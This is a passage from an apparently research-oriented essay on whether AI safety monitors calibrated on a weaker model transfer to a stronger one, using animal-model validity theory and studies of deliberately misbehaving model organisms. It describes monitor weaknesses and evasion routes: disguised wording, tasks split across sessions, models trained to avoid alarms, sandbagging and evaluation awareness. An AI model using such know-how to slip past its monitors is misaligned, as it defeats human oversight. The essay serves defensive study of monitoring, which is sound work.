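Construct validity is the hardest to score because it depends on whether the helplessness theory is true of people. Belzung and Lemoine note that helpless animals show a cognitive bias similar to that of depressed patients, which supports the model's construct validity. But Willner also required that the animal's behaviour be unambiguous to interpret, and researchers can't tell what a dog believes from its passivity.

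### Belzung and Lemoine's five criteria

Belzung and Lemoine found that the term "construct validity" had become too broad. Some researchers used it for theories about symptoms, others for biological causes or early upbringing, and most discussed only one of these. Their scheme divides the course of an illness into stages. An organism starts with certain genes, early experience may leave it vulnerable, and a later trigger makes it ill. Altered processes in the body then produce symptoms, which treatment may reduce. An animal model can match the human illness at some stages but not others, so Belzung and Lemoine score each stage separately.

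*Homological validity* concerns the choice of species and strain. The roundworm *C. elegans* is a poor choice for studying how depression shrinks the hippocampus, a part of the human brain, but a better one for studying basic stress responses that involve serotonin. Rats of the Flinders Sensitive Line are prone to depression-like states, unlike those of the Flinders Resistant Line.

*Pathogenic validity* is the degree to which the illness arises in the same way in the animal as in people, with separate parts for early influences and later triggers. Taking rat pups from their mothers for three hours a day during their first two weeks makes them more likely to show depression-like behaviour as adults. This matches early influences in people well, but it is not a trigger. The causes can be physically different as long as they mean the same thing to the organism, so a rodent's fear of a cat can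 correspond to a person's fear of a bear.

A model has *mechanistic validity* if the same mental or biological processes produce the symptoms in both species. *Face validity* keeps roughly its old meaning but covers biological markers as well as behaviour. For example, nest building can stand for a person's daily activities, and the rodent hormone corticosterone for human cortisol. A model has *predictive validity* if triggers and treatments have the same observable effects in both species, regardless of the processes that produce those effects.

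Belzung and Lemoine score an animal model separately on cause, mechanism and response to treatment, because a model can match the human disorder on some of these and not on others. Removing a rodent's olfactory bulbs, which process smell, alters the brain in ways that resemble depression, and antidepressants reverse the effects. But people who lose their sense of smell do not become depressed as a result, so this model does well on mechanism and treatment and badly on cause. A model of panic disorder can do well on cause and badly on mechanism. Lactate or caffeine can trigger panic attacks, so researchers can reproduce the link between trigger and symptoms while knowing little about the mechanism.

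### Scoring animal models out of 100

Belzung and Lemoine suggested turning such criteria into scores. Ferreira, Veening-Griffioen and colleagues (2019) did so in *A standardised framework to identify optimal animal models for efficacy assessment*, which introduced the Framework to Identify Models of Disease. They read 78 publications and collected the properties that researchers had used to justify their animal models. They sorted these into eight domains: epidemiology (age and sex), symptoms and natural history, genetics, biochemistry, cause, tissue damage, response to drugs, and the outcomes that experimenters measure. Symptoms were by far the most common justification.

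Each domain is worth 12.5 points, divided equally among its questions. The domain for symptoms has five questions worth 2.5 points each, while the domain for cause has one question worth all 12.5. Whether the disease has the same cause therefore counts five times as much as whether it is equally severe. No evidence supports this weighting. *Levelling the Translational Gap for Animal to Human Efficacy Data* (2020), a later paper by the same team, explains that they considered different weights for different kinds of disease but had no statistical basis for choosing them.

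The framework also measures how thoroughly researchers have studied an animal model. A model counts as "highly validated" if at least 81% of the questions about it have a definite answer. A definite "no" counts as an answer, so a model could in principle be highly validated and score zero. The team deliberately separated "validated" from "predictive". They define a validated animal model as one with well-defined, reproducible characteristics, and they always tie validation to a *context of use*, the stated purpose and conditions for which a test has been shown to be good enough. A developer who calls a monitor validated may likewise mean only that people have tested it extensively.

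A pilot comparison of two rodents with type 2 diabetes, the ZDF rat and the db/db mouse, found only minor differences. The team later pooled experiments on diabetes drugs and found that the two animals responded similarly to all of them except exenatide, which worked better in the rat. The first full comparison was for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease caused by mutations in a single gene. It compared the mdx mouse, which most researchers use, with a line of golden retrievers that have the disease.

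| | mdx mouse | Golden retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Total score out of 100 | 67.8 | 65.4 |
| Questions answered "unclear" | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Drug studies available | 32 | 3 |
| Stronger domains | Response to drugs, measured outcomes | Age and sex, symptoms, tissue damage |

The totals are almost equal, but the two animals received the same answer on fewer than half of the questions. The dog's illness looks and progresses more like the human one. The mouse scored nearly as high mainly because researchers had tested far more drugs on it, so its score partly reflects how widely it is used. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the dog is probably the better guide for drugs meant to slow muscle degeneration, and advise researchers to choose an animal based on the biological pathways a drug affects rather than the total score. They have not shown that animals with higher scores predict human results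 better, or that two people filling in the questionnaire would agree.

### Which criterion matters most

Researchers use animal models to forecast what will happen in patients, so predictive validity may be the most important criterion. Geyer and Markou, whose criteria Belzung and Lemoine reviewed, regarded it as crucial, and *Considerations for the selection and phenotyping of mouse models*, a guide for Alzheimer's research, calls it the paramount consideration. *Awareness and perspectives of translational assessment tools in preclinical research* (Pistollato, Tripodi and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 105 biomedical professionals, in which 69% rated predictive validity very important, compared with 60% for similarity of mechanism. The respondents chose to take part, and an animal-protection organisation ran the survey, so these figures may not represent the field.

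Predictive validity is difficult to use, however, because researchers can confirm it only after they have human results. Athéa and Heck (2026) raise this among several complaints about Willner's criteria in *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*. In practice, researchers check an animal model against drugs that already work. According to Planchez, Surget and Belzung (2019), in *Animal models of major depression*, the field accepts an animal model of depression only if existing antidepressants work in it. This introduces a bias, because such a model may find only new drugs that act like the old ones.

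In the forced swim test, an experimenter puts a rodent in a tank of water from which it can't escape, and after a while it stops swimming. Antidepressants make it swim for longer, so many researchers came to read immobility as despair, but the animal may just be saving energy. Relying on such tests could also lead researchers to reject a whole class of useful drugs. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* describes anxiety tests in which an animal risks punishment to get a reward. Benzodiazepines change the animal's behaviour in these tests, but SSRIs, which also relieve anxiety in people, do not do so consistently.

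Researchers usually check an animal model of depression by testing whether it responds to standard antidepressants, but a model of the illness in patients whom these drugs do not help should not respond to them. Planchez and colleagues suggest that a poor understanding of validity may be one reason researchers have introduced hardly any new classes of antidepressant since the 1990s.

The same bias could affect AI monitors. If a developer keeps only the test cases that existing monitors flag, a new monitor that resembles the old ones will score well, and misbehaviour that all of them miss will be left out of the test.

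Other researchers put theory first. Van der Staay, Arndt and Nordquist (2009), in *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders*, consider construct validity the most important criterion because theory tells researchers how to interpret their data. They give face validity the least weight, since the same behaviour can serve different functions in different species. Sjoberg (2017), in *Logical fallacies in animal model research*, also distrusts outward resemblance, and favours mechanistic and predictive validity. One of Sjoberg's examples is a strain of rat used to study attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) which, like many patients, prefers a small immediate reward to a larger delayed one. Research suggests that patients choose the immediate reward to shorten the overall wait. Researchers can't explain the rules of the experiment to rats, so the rats' choice may have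 a different cause.

For many mental disorders, researchers don't know the mechanism in people, so they can't compare it with the mechanism in an animal model. Sjoberg accepts that face validity may matter more for ADHD, which doctors diagnose from behaviour alone. Developers of AI monitors have a similar problem when they can see that a model has misbehaved but not what inside it was the cause.

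Athéa and Heck argue that an animal model's validity depends on the purpose of the research. For example, two kinds of mouse carry the mutation behind Huntington's disease, which gradually destroys part of the brain. R6/2 mice fall ill quickly and suit short experiments, while zQ175 mice decline slowly and are better for studying changes that precede symptoms. Athéa and Heck compare a model with its target by asking whether the two share the same structures, whether those structures have the same functions, whether the same phenomena occur in both, and whether the same intervention has the same effect. They then grade each similarity by the quality of the measurements on both sides. For instance, researchers often judge a mouse's anxiety by how long it stays in the exposed arms of a raised maze. This is doubtful evidence of anxiety, so Athéa and Heck would call any resemblance to anxious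 patients controversial, however closely the measurements match.

### Predictive validity as a correlation

None of these schemes quantifies the value of a better stand-in. Scannell and Bosley (2016) tried to do so in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. They wanted to explain why the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratories became able to screen far more compounds.

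In Scannell and Bosley's simulation, each candidate drug has a score *Y* on some test, such as an animal experiment, and a score *R* on the outcome that matters, such as success in patients. Predictive validity is how closely the ranking by *Y* matches the ranking by *R*, given enough data to remove random noise. They measure it by the correlation ρ between the two scores. A ρ of 1 means the test ranks the candidates perfectly. A ρ of 0 means the test doesn't help predict the outcome, which can happen even if the test gives the same result every time it is repeated.

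They assume that *Y* and *R* together follow a bell-shaped distribution. Candidates above a threshold on *Y* go forward, and those above a threshold on *R* are real successes. The quantity of interest is the positive predictive value, here the share of candidates going forward that are real successes. Laboratories can raise it by setting a higher threshold on *Y*, but they then have to screen more candidates. A laboratory that accepts one candidate in a thousand has to test about a thousand to find one.

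Over much of the range they examined, raising ρ by 0.1 improved the positive predictive value more than screening ten times as many candidates did. When ρ was very low, extra screening had almost no effect. Combining several weaker tests also worked less well than using one good test. In one set of simulations, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 found one real success for every 14 candidates screened. Two tests at 0.7 needed 33 candidates and three tests at 0.6 needed 70, and a smaller share of the candidates they passed were real successes. A second test could even make decisions worse if it correlated closely with the first but poorly with the outcome, and the same could happen when a developer combines several similar monitors.

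These results apply to searches in which successes are rare, as they are in early drug research. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that productivity has declined because the best animal models lead to cures and then fall out of use, leaving researchers with diseases for which only poor models exist. They also recommend that researchers state the conditions under which a test is valid, as physicists do for classical mechanics, which works for a jumping flea but not for electrons.

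### Choosing among monitor designs

A developer who tests several monitor designs on the source model and keeps the best one faces the same trade-off. Each design can be scored on each model by how many standard deviations its accuracy is above or below average. If the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the chosen design's expected score on the target model is ρ times its expected score on the source model. On the source model, the best of 10 designs should score about 1.54, and the best of 100 about 2.51.

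With a correlation of 0.5, choosing the best of 10 designs therefore gives an expected gain of 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77 standard deviations on the target model. With a correlation of 0.3, choosing the best of 100 gives 0.3 × 2.51 = 0.75, a slightly smaller gain for ten times as much testing.

| Designs tested | Expected gain at ρ = 0.3 | Expected gain at ρ = 0.4 | Expected gain at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
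| 10 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.30 | 1.62 |

The increase in correlation needed to offset a tenfold reduction in testing depends on the starting correlation and the number of designs tested. An increase from 0.3 to 0.4 makes up for testing 100 designs instead of 1,000, but not for testing 10 instead of 100. An increase from 0.4 to 0.5 doesn't fully make up for either reduction, though it comes close for 100 instead of 1,000.

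The larger search also produces a more misleading result. Suppose recall averages 60% across designs on both models, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The developer who tested 10 designs at a correlation of 0.5 would see about 75% recall on the source model and get about 68% on the target. The developer who tested 100 designs at a correlation of 0.3 would see about 85% on the source model and also get about 68% on the target.

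A correlation can help a developer choose between monitors, but it can't show whether the chosen one is good enough. If every monitor lost 20 percentage points of recall on the target model, their ranking and the correlation would stay the same. AUROC has a similar limitation.

Estimating the correlation is difficult too. Drug researchers can't give hundreds of untested compounds to people to see how well an animal model ranked them. AI developers can test many monitor designs on both models once the target model exists, but they need a lot of designs to get a precise estimate. If the correlation across 10 designs is 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.86. With 100 designs, it still runs from about 0.34 to 0.63.

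### The five criteria applied to monitors

Belzung and Lemoine wrote their criteria for psychiatry and thought they might suit other branches of medicine. Applying them to monitors takes them further from their original use. In this analogy, the source model is the animal, the target model is the patient, and misbehaviour is the disease. Training corresponds roughly to genes and early life, and the prompt or situation that sets off the misbehaviour corresponds to the later trigger. The monitor has no exact counterpart, but it is more like a diagnostic test than a drug because it detects misbehaviour and does not treat it.

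Face validity changes the most when these criteria are applied to safety monitors. Psychiatrists distrust outward resemblance because they care about what causes the symptoms, but a text classifier's only input is the text. If the target model's dangerous answers look different from those the classifier was calibrated on, it may miss them even when the cause is the same. Attackers exploit this by renaming chemical reagents as food flavourings, which changes the wording but not the meaning.

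| Criterion | Question about a monitor | Where the translation is strained |
|---|---|---|
| Homological | Are the source and target models close enough in design, training data and version? | Related species share ancestors, but a developer may train two models with the same family name separately. |
| Pathogenic | Did the misbehaviour arise in the same way in both models, through similar training and in similar situations? | The developer may have trained the source model to misbehave on purpose, and may not know how misbehaviour would arise in the target model. |
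| Mechanistic | Do the same internal processes produce the misbehaviour and the signal that the monitor reads? | This matters most for probes. A text classifier may work without it. |
| Face | Do the two models' unsafe answers, written reasoning and activations look alike? | Resemblance is weak evidence in psychiatry, but it is what a text classifier relies on. |
| Predictive | Do the same situations provoke misbehaviour in both models, and do the monitors that work best on the source model also work best on the target? | Monitors do not treat anything, so the part about treatment fits loosely. A good ranking also does not set the threshold. |

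## Can likeness to a weaker system justify claims about a stronger one?

Validity criteria specify which likenesses to look for between a stand-in and its target, but not when those likenesses justify a prediction. Philosophers of science have argued about this for decades, mostly with animal experiments in mind. Statisticians and computer scientists have instead worked out which assumptions would allow a result from one population to apply to another.

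### Animals as a source of hypotheses

LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, distinguish two uses of animals. Researchers can study an animal to get ideas about people, which they then test by other means, or they can treat the animal result as evidence about people. LaFollette and Shanks accept the first use and doubt the second.

The second use relies on an analogy. Because the animal and people share certain properties, if the animal has a further property, people probably have it too. LaFollette and Shanks argue that this analogy supports a causal claim only if the shared properties are causal, they are causally connected to the further property, and there are no causally relevant differences between the animal and people.

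The last condition is the hardest to meet. Cats, rats, pigs and people can all get rid of phenol by attaching another molecule to it, but they use these molecules in different proportions. People attach sulphate to 80% of it and glucuronic acid to 12%, while rats attach them to 45% and 40%. Pigs use little sulphate, and cats use little glucuronic acid. Closely related species can differ too. Cancer tests in rats and mice gave the same result for only 70% of substances, and for 51% when researchers compared tumours at specific sites. Even a shared mechanism can produce different results if it interacts with mechanisms that only one species has. TGN1412 bound to the same protein in monkeys and people, but the protein was on different cells in the two species.

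Defenders of animal tests could cite a good record, whatever the reason for it, but that record has to include false alarms. LaFollette and Shanks discuss the claim that all of the roughly 30 chemicals known to cause cancer in people also cause it in rats. That claim leaves out chemicals that cause cancer only in rats, and in one comparison rats developed cancer from 19 of 20 chemicals that were probably harmless to people. A good record also supports a prediction about a new chemical only if the chemicals already tested are representative of it. If 24 of the 30 had belonged to one family of hydrocarbons, the record would mainly show that rats and people respond alike to that family.

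The same objection applies to a developer whose monitors have kept working through five model releases. If the developer trained all five models by much the same method, the monitors' record is weak evidence that they will work on a sixth model trained by a new method.

### The extrapolator's circle

LaFollette and Shanks add that researchers could rule out relevant differences only by testing people, which animal tests are supposed to avoid. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the *extrapolator's circle* in the 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. To know that a stand-in is like the target in the relevant respects, researchers must already know how the target works, and then they no longer need the stand-in. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the book, presents this as a dilemma: researchers can't justify the extrapolation without testing the target, but once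 they have tested it, the stand-in seems to add nothing.

Developers of monitors face the same dilemma. To be sure that recall on the source model will hold on the target model, a developer needs to know that the target's unsafe cases receive similar scores. But a developer with enough of those cases to show this could measure recall on them directly.

The developer may have some unsafe cases from the target model, but too few to estimate the monitor's miss rate precisely. If the monitor flags all 20 cases in a fair sample, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 cases without a miss. A developer with only 20 cases can therefore still learn something from the source model, given independent reason to think the two models are alike.

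### Comparing only the steps that may differ

Steel avoids the circle with *comparative process tracing*, which requires only partial knowledge of the target. Researchers first work out, step by step, how the cause produces the effect in the stand-in. They then compare the two systems only at the steps where a significant difference is likely. They can reduce the comparisons further by choosing a late step that every route to the effect must pass through, which Steel calls a bottleneck. If the cause has the same influence on the bottleneck in both systems, differences at earlier steps don't matter.

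Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould. It caused cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, so researchers needed to know which animal was the better guide to people. People exposed to aflatoxin had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. Researchers couldn't ethically give people aflatoxin, so they compared how the three species process it. The first stage of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second stage, mice neutralised the resulting compound very effectively, but rats and people did not. The compound bound to DNA in rat liver cells, and those cells had unusually many mutations of one type. Researchers found the same type of mutation in human cells in the laboratory, and concluded that the rat was the better guide.

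Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that this doesn't escape the circle. Each comparison required a study of people or human cells, which they argue made the rat study redundant. This seems too strong, because the human cells showed genetic damage, not tumours, and the evidence that such damage leads to tumours came from the rats.

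Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that researchers may identify the wrong bottleneck, or the cause may also act by a route that bypasses it. For example, doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. In a large trial, 4.5% of patients taking either of two such drugs died of irregular heartbeats or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on placebo. The drugs had activated a second mechanism that nobody suspected.

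Steel's method suits monitors better in one respect, because the developer knows where the bottleneck is. A change in the target's training or internal workings can affect a text classifier's score only by changing the text, and a probe's score only by changing the activations. The developer can therefore skip the earlier steps and compare the scores that similar cases receive in the two models. The comparison is easy for harmless cases. To produce unsafe ones, the developer can use jailbreaks or train a copy of the target to misbehave. If those cases score alike in both models, the monitor probably transfers to misbehaviour of that kind.

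The method works less well for misbehaviour that the target has never shown. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that in the aflatoxin case researchers had already observed both the suspected cause and effect in people. Often neither has happened yet. Suppose a trial in one country finds that free bed nets reduce malaria. The nets work only if people hang them properly, and in some places people use them for fishing. Data from a country where nobody has handed out nets can't show how people there would use them. Similarly, if a target model has never sabotaged its developer's code, its transcripts can't show what score the monitor would give such sabotage.

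Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately, for instance by trying the nets on local mosquitoes before giving any out. Similarly, a developer can run a transcript of another model's sabotage through the target and check the probe's score. This shows whether the probe detects sabotage when the target reads a transcript of it, but the activations may differ when the target carries out the sabotage itself. Khosrowi also suggests asking local people how they would use the nets, but a model that would sabotage code might also lie about it.

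A monitor's known bottleneck also applies only to its score, and an agent can cause harm that the score doesn't reflect. For example, an agent could spread a harmful task over several sessions, and a monitor that checks one session at a time would rate each one harmless.

### Transporting a miss rate

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask which assumptions would justify applying a result from one population to another. They call this *transportability*. In their simplest example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the treatment's average effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, the researchers can average the trial's effects across ages, weighting each by the share of New Yorkers of that age.

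The same weighting works for a monitor's miss rate, which is the share of unsafe cases that it fails to flag, or one minus recall:

miss rate on the target = Σ *m*(*z*) × *q*(*z*)

The sum runs over conditions *z*, such as short and long transcripts. The developer measures *m*(*z*), the miss rate in condition *z*, on the source model. The weight *q*(*z*) is the share of the target's unsafe cases that fall in condition *z*.

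Suppose a monitor misses 2% of short unsafe transcripts and 20% of long ones. On the source model, 90% of unsafe transcripts are short, so the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. The target model takes on longer tasks, and only 40% of its unsafe transcripts are short, so the overall miss rate is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8%. The overall miss rate more than triples even though the monitor's miss rate at each length is unchanged.

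The weights for the miss rate must describe the target's unsafe transcripts, but a developer can easily take them from ordinary traffic by mistake. If 90% of all the target's transcripts are short but only 40% of the unsafe ones are, this mistake gives a predicted miss rate of 3.8% when the true rate is 12.8%. The false positive rate is easier to carry over from the weaker model, because its weights describe harmless transcripts, which are plentiful.

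### When the formula fails

The formula gives the wrong answer if the miss rate within a condition changes as well. Suppose length has no effect on the monitor, which catches all crude misbehaviour and misses 40% of subtle misbehaviour. On the source model, 5% of short unsafe transcripts and 50% of long ones contain subtle misbehaviour, which produces the miss rates of 2% and 20%. Length is then only a proxy for subtlety, and the relationship between the two may differ in the target model.

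| Model | Short share of unsafe transcripts | Subtle share of unsafe transcripts | Formula's prediction | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 90% | 9.5% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Target A: more long tasks, otherwise alike | 40% | 32% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Target B: same misbehaviour, but wordier | 40% | 9.5% | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| Target C: more long tasks, and subtler in short ones | 40% | 42% | 12.8% | 16.8% |

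In target C, the subtle share of short unsafe transcripts rises from 5% to 30%, so the monitor misses 12% of short unsafe transcripts instead of 2%. In target B, the transcripts are longer only because the model uses more words, so the developer would have done better not to adjust the source figure. All three targets produce the same mix of lengths, so the developer can't use length data to determine which target is real.

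Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the same problem by replacing age with language skill. If New Yorkers have different language skills because they are older, the researchers need to adjust the result. If New Yorkers just learn languages earlier, no adjustment is needed. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result carries over depends on why the two populations differ, which statistics alone may not show. They ask researchers to draw a diagram of the causes at work and mark every point where the populations might differ. Leaving a point unmarked means assuming that the populations are alike there. If the populations might differ at every point, researchers can't use anything from the first population.

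A frozen text classifier gives the same text the same score whichever model wrote it, so the developer doesn't need to recheck that step on the stronger model. If *z* stood for the complete text, the formula would be exact, but the developer would need to know how often the target produces each unsafe text. This is the extrapolator's circle again, because finding that out requires the direct study of the target that extrapolation was meant to avoid. With a frozen probe, the scoring step needs rechecking too, since the same text produces different activations in a different model and can therefore get a different score.

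Khosrowi reaches a similar conclusion about economics. Populations can differ in how common a condition is, how strongly it affects the outcome, and which causes operate. Reweighting corrects only for how common the condition is, and checking for the other two differences tends to require knowledge of the target population that researchers lack.

A measurement can also lose its meaning once people act on it. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, if cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug companies will sell products that lower it, and researchers then have to reassess what a lower level means for the heart. Similarly, if developers trained a target model to avoid alarms, a low monitor score might no longer indicate good behaviour.

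### What a guaranteed threshold assumes

Some methods for setting a threshold, such as *conformal risk control*, come with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a developer wants at most 1% of harmless transcripts to raise an alarm. The developer scores 999 harmless transcripts and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. A new harmless transcript is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten and raising an alarm.

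This argument requires the new transcript and the 999 old ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any set of scores. It doesn't require bell-shaped scores or even a good monitor. Changing the model can break the exchangeability assumption. If the target's harmless transcripts tend to score higher than the source's, more than 1% of them will raise an alarm. Guarantees on misses can fail in the same way. A threshold calibrated to keep the miss rate below 4% on the source model in the table would miss 12.8% of target A's unsafe transcripts.

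Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use conformal risk control for monitors that score an output step by step and raise an alarm at the first bad score. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary, reports that with false alarms limited to 20%, the monitor caught about 80% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Mistral-7B and about 75% of those from the more capable Claude Haiku 4.5. The calibration data included solutions from both models, so these results don't show that a threshold set on one would work on the other. Limiting false alarms also doesn't guarantee detection. The method caught over 99% of the harmful outputs in one collection of conversations and 32% of the harmful conversations in another.

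In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) make the stronger assumption that all cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. In their system, a probe on a one-billion-parameter Llama model scores every input, and a second probe decides which inputs to send to another model for checking. At a chosen level of confidence, the system can guarantee either a limit on how many inputs it sends or a minimum accuracy. They calibrated it on one half of each test set and evaluated it on the other half. This split fits their assumption well, but a developer who switches to a new model can't be sure that the assumption still holds.

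*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for using tests to predict a model's behaviour in real use: enough cases, test inputs that represent that use, and results that hold beyond the items tested. A conformal guarantee accounts for the limited number of cases but assumes they are representative.

Recalibrating on the stronger model's harmless transcripts restores only the guarantee on false alarms. Even transcripts from that model can become unrepresentative, because users' requests depend partly on how the model responds, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out. The paper recommends that regulators require developers to state which tasks, users, tools and model versions their evidence covers.

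### How far the animal analogy holds

AI developers can study a target model much more directly than doctors can study people. They can run thousands of identical copies on the same request, then change one word and run them again. They can read the model's activations and alter them to see what happens. They can train models of many sizes and check whether a monitor's accuracy follows a trend. LaFollette and Shanks' complaint that only tests on the target could settle the matter is a weaker objection here, because a developer can often run those tests before release. Outside researchers who can't get the target's weights are in a position closer to that of doctors.

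In other respects, animal researchers have the advantage. Green's *Animal Models of Human Disease* describes the view that shared ancestry justifies inferences from animals to people, because evolution has preserved many basic mechanisms across species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) notes that artificial neural networks used as substitutes for animals have no such shared history, so it is unclear how far results from them extend. Two AI models are usually more alike than a network and an animal. They may have the same architecture and training data, and one may be a further-trained version of the other. But a developer can change any of this between releases.

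Shared ancestry can also mislead. Chimpanzees share about 99% of their protein-coding genetic sequences with people, yet researchers in the 1980s and 1990s found that chimpanzees infected with HIV did not develop the AIDS symptoms seen in people. Similarly, the fact that two AI models belong to the same product family is weak evidence that a monitor calibrated on one will work on the other.

Human biology also changes very little from one drug trial to the next, so toxicologists could pool results for thousands of drugs and calculate how often animal tests were right about humans. AI developers get only a few new target models a year, and their older results may come from training methods they have since abandoned.

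A source model is often a weaker version of the target model, whereas a rat is not a weaker version of a person. This helps the developer if a monitor's accuracy changes smoothly as models improve, but it doesn't help with misbehaviour that no earlier model was capable of. Models may also be aware that they are being evaluated, which toxicologists don't have to worry about with rats.

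## Do monitors tested on implanted misbehaviour catch misbehaviour that arises by itself?

Much of what researchers know about detecting hidden goals and lies comes from tests on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. They have few alternatives. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, hacked companies and tried to mislead people, but these are too few to measure a monitor's recall. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that researchers have no examples of a highly capable model lying strategically to hide its own goals, which may be the case they care about most.

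A model organism can supply hundreds of cases with known labels. But a researcher decided how its misbehaviour would arise, so a monitor that catches it may miss misbehaviour that arises in other ways.

### Three types of model organism

Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* sorts model organisms by purpose. *Natural* organisms show how realistic training could go wrong. Researchers change one thing in an ordinary training process, for instance by rewarding a model for written reasoning that looks good to a monitor, and observe the effect. This can show that a failure is plausible, but not how often it will happen in other models.

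To make a *constructed* organism, researchers deliberately train a model to have the property they want to study, using methods no company would use on a real product. For example, they may train it on false facts that give it a reason to fake obedience. They hope to learn how a real model with that property would behave. Ward would have more confidence in such results if several independent training methods produced the same behaviour.

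A *worst-case* organism makes the problem as hard as possible. One example is a password-locked model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If a safety method works on an organism that is harder to handle than any real model, it should work on real models too. One commenter objected that hoping the organism is harder is bad security practice, and that organisms can be used to demonstrate a failure but never to rule one out. Ward replied that researchers need good reasons to believe the organism is harder. A monitor that misses misbehaviour in any organism therefore has a real gap, but catching it is informative only to the extent that the organism is realistic or difficult.

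Biologists similarly distinguish between knockout mice, in which they disable one gene to find out what it does, and disease models, for which they choose an illness and look for a way to give it to the animal. The AI counterpart of a knockout is a model that has skipped one stage of training, such as learning to refuse requests, which Ward counts as natural. Most model organisms used to test monitors are closer to disease models, because the researcher picks a symptom and trains the model until it appears. The symptom may have a different cause in a real case, so these model organisms tend to be weak on what Belzung and Lemoine call pathogenic validity. Unlike biologists, AI developers can rerun the training process they suspect of causing the problem.

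### Traces left by the training

Implanting a behaviour can also leave traces that make it unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 models with implanted behaviours to the models they were made from. The researchers ran the same random web text through both models in each pair and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference revealed the implanted behaviour even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". An AI agent with access to these clues identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

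This is one of the few studies to use the same training method at several model sizes. The researchers implanted the same false facts in four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found readable traces of the training across that range, so using a larger model doesn't remove the problem. But they measured how easily the training could be identified and didn't test how much misbehaviour a monitor would catch. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well.

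A monitor that learns to recognise such marks will fail on a model that doesn't have them. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, found an extreme example with a detector for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Its recall was 89% in a test that mixed text from different models, but fell to 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model. The detector had learned to recognise which model wrote the text.

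Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method used to implant a behaviour affects how easily it can be detected. They used seven training methods to implant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 models with about a billion parameters each. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to identify the quirks with four methods of reading activations. Success varied greatly with the training method, and the reading method that worked best for one quirk was often not the best for another. The most consistent finding was that quirks were often harder to identify when the researchers had built them into a normal stage of the model's training, which is the more realistic approach.

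### Damage to the organism

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to whether an organism misbehaves and too little to what else the training did to it. They propose three criteria:

- **Installation.** The organism shows the behaviour when its trigger is present and not otherwise.
- **Preserved ability.** It keeps the general knowledge and chat quality of the model it was made from.
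- **Naturalness.** An AI judge can't tell its written reasoning from the original model's, and its activations don't give away the purpose of the training.

They applied these criteria to 80 released organisms built on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Each followed a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. Their chat quality was 86% of the original model's, but the naturalness of their reasoning was only 47%, where 100% means indistinguishable from the original model. The organisms' original training had rewarded a single word, "yes" or "no", and a damaged organism could give no reason when asked to explain a decision. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which repaired much of the damage.

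They then checked whether an organism's health predicts how well tools can uncover its hidden behaviour. One of these tools, the logit lens, converts activations from the middle of a model into the words they most resemble. The Jacobian lens is a refined version of the logit lens.

| Organisms | Measure of health | Where the hidden behaviour showed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 with harmless quirks, 1 billion parameters | General knowledge | Logit lens | +0.76 |
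| Same | Chat quality | Logit lens | +0.61 |
| Same | Natural reasoning | Logit lens | +0.58 |
| Medical, biased by patient's race, 8 billion parameters | Medical accuracy | Jacobian lens | +0.49 |
| Same | Medical accuracy | Written reasoning | +0.34 |
| Medical, biased by patient's gender, 8 billion parameters | Chat quality | Jacobian lens | −0.40 |

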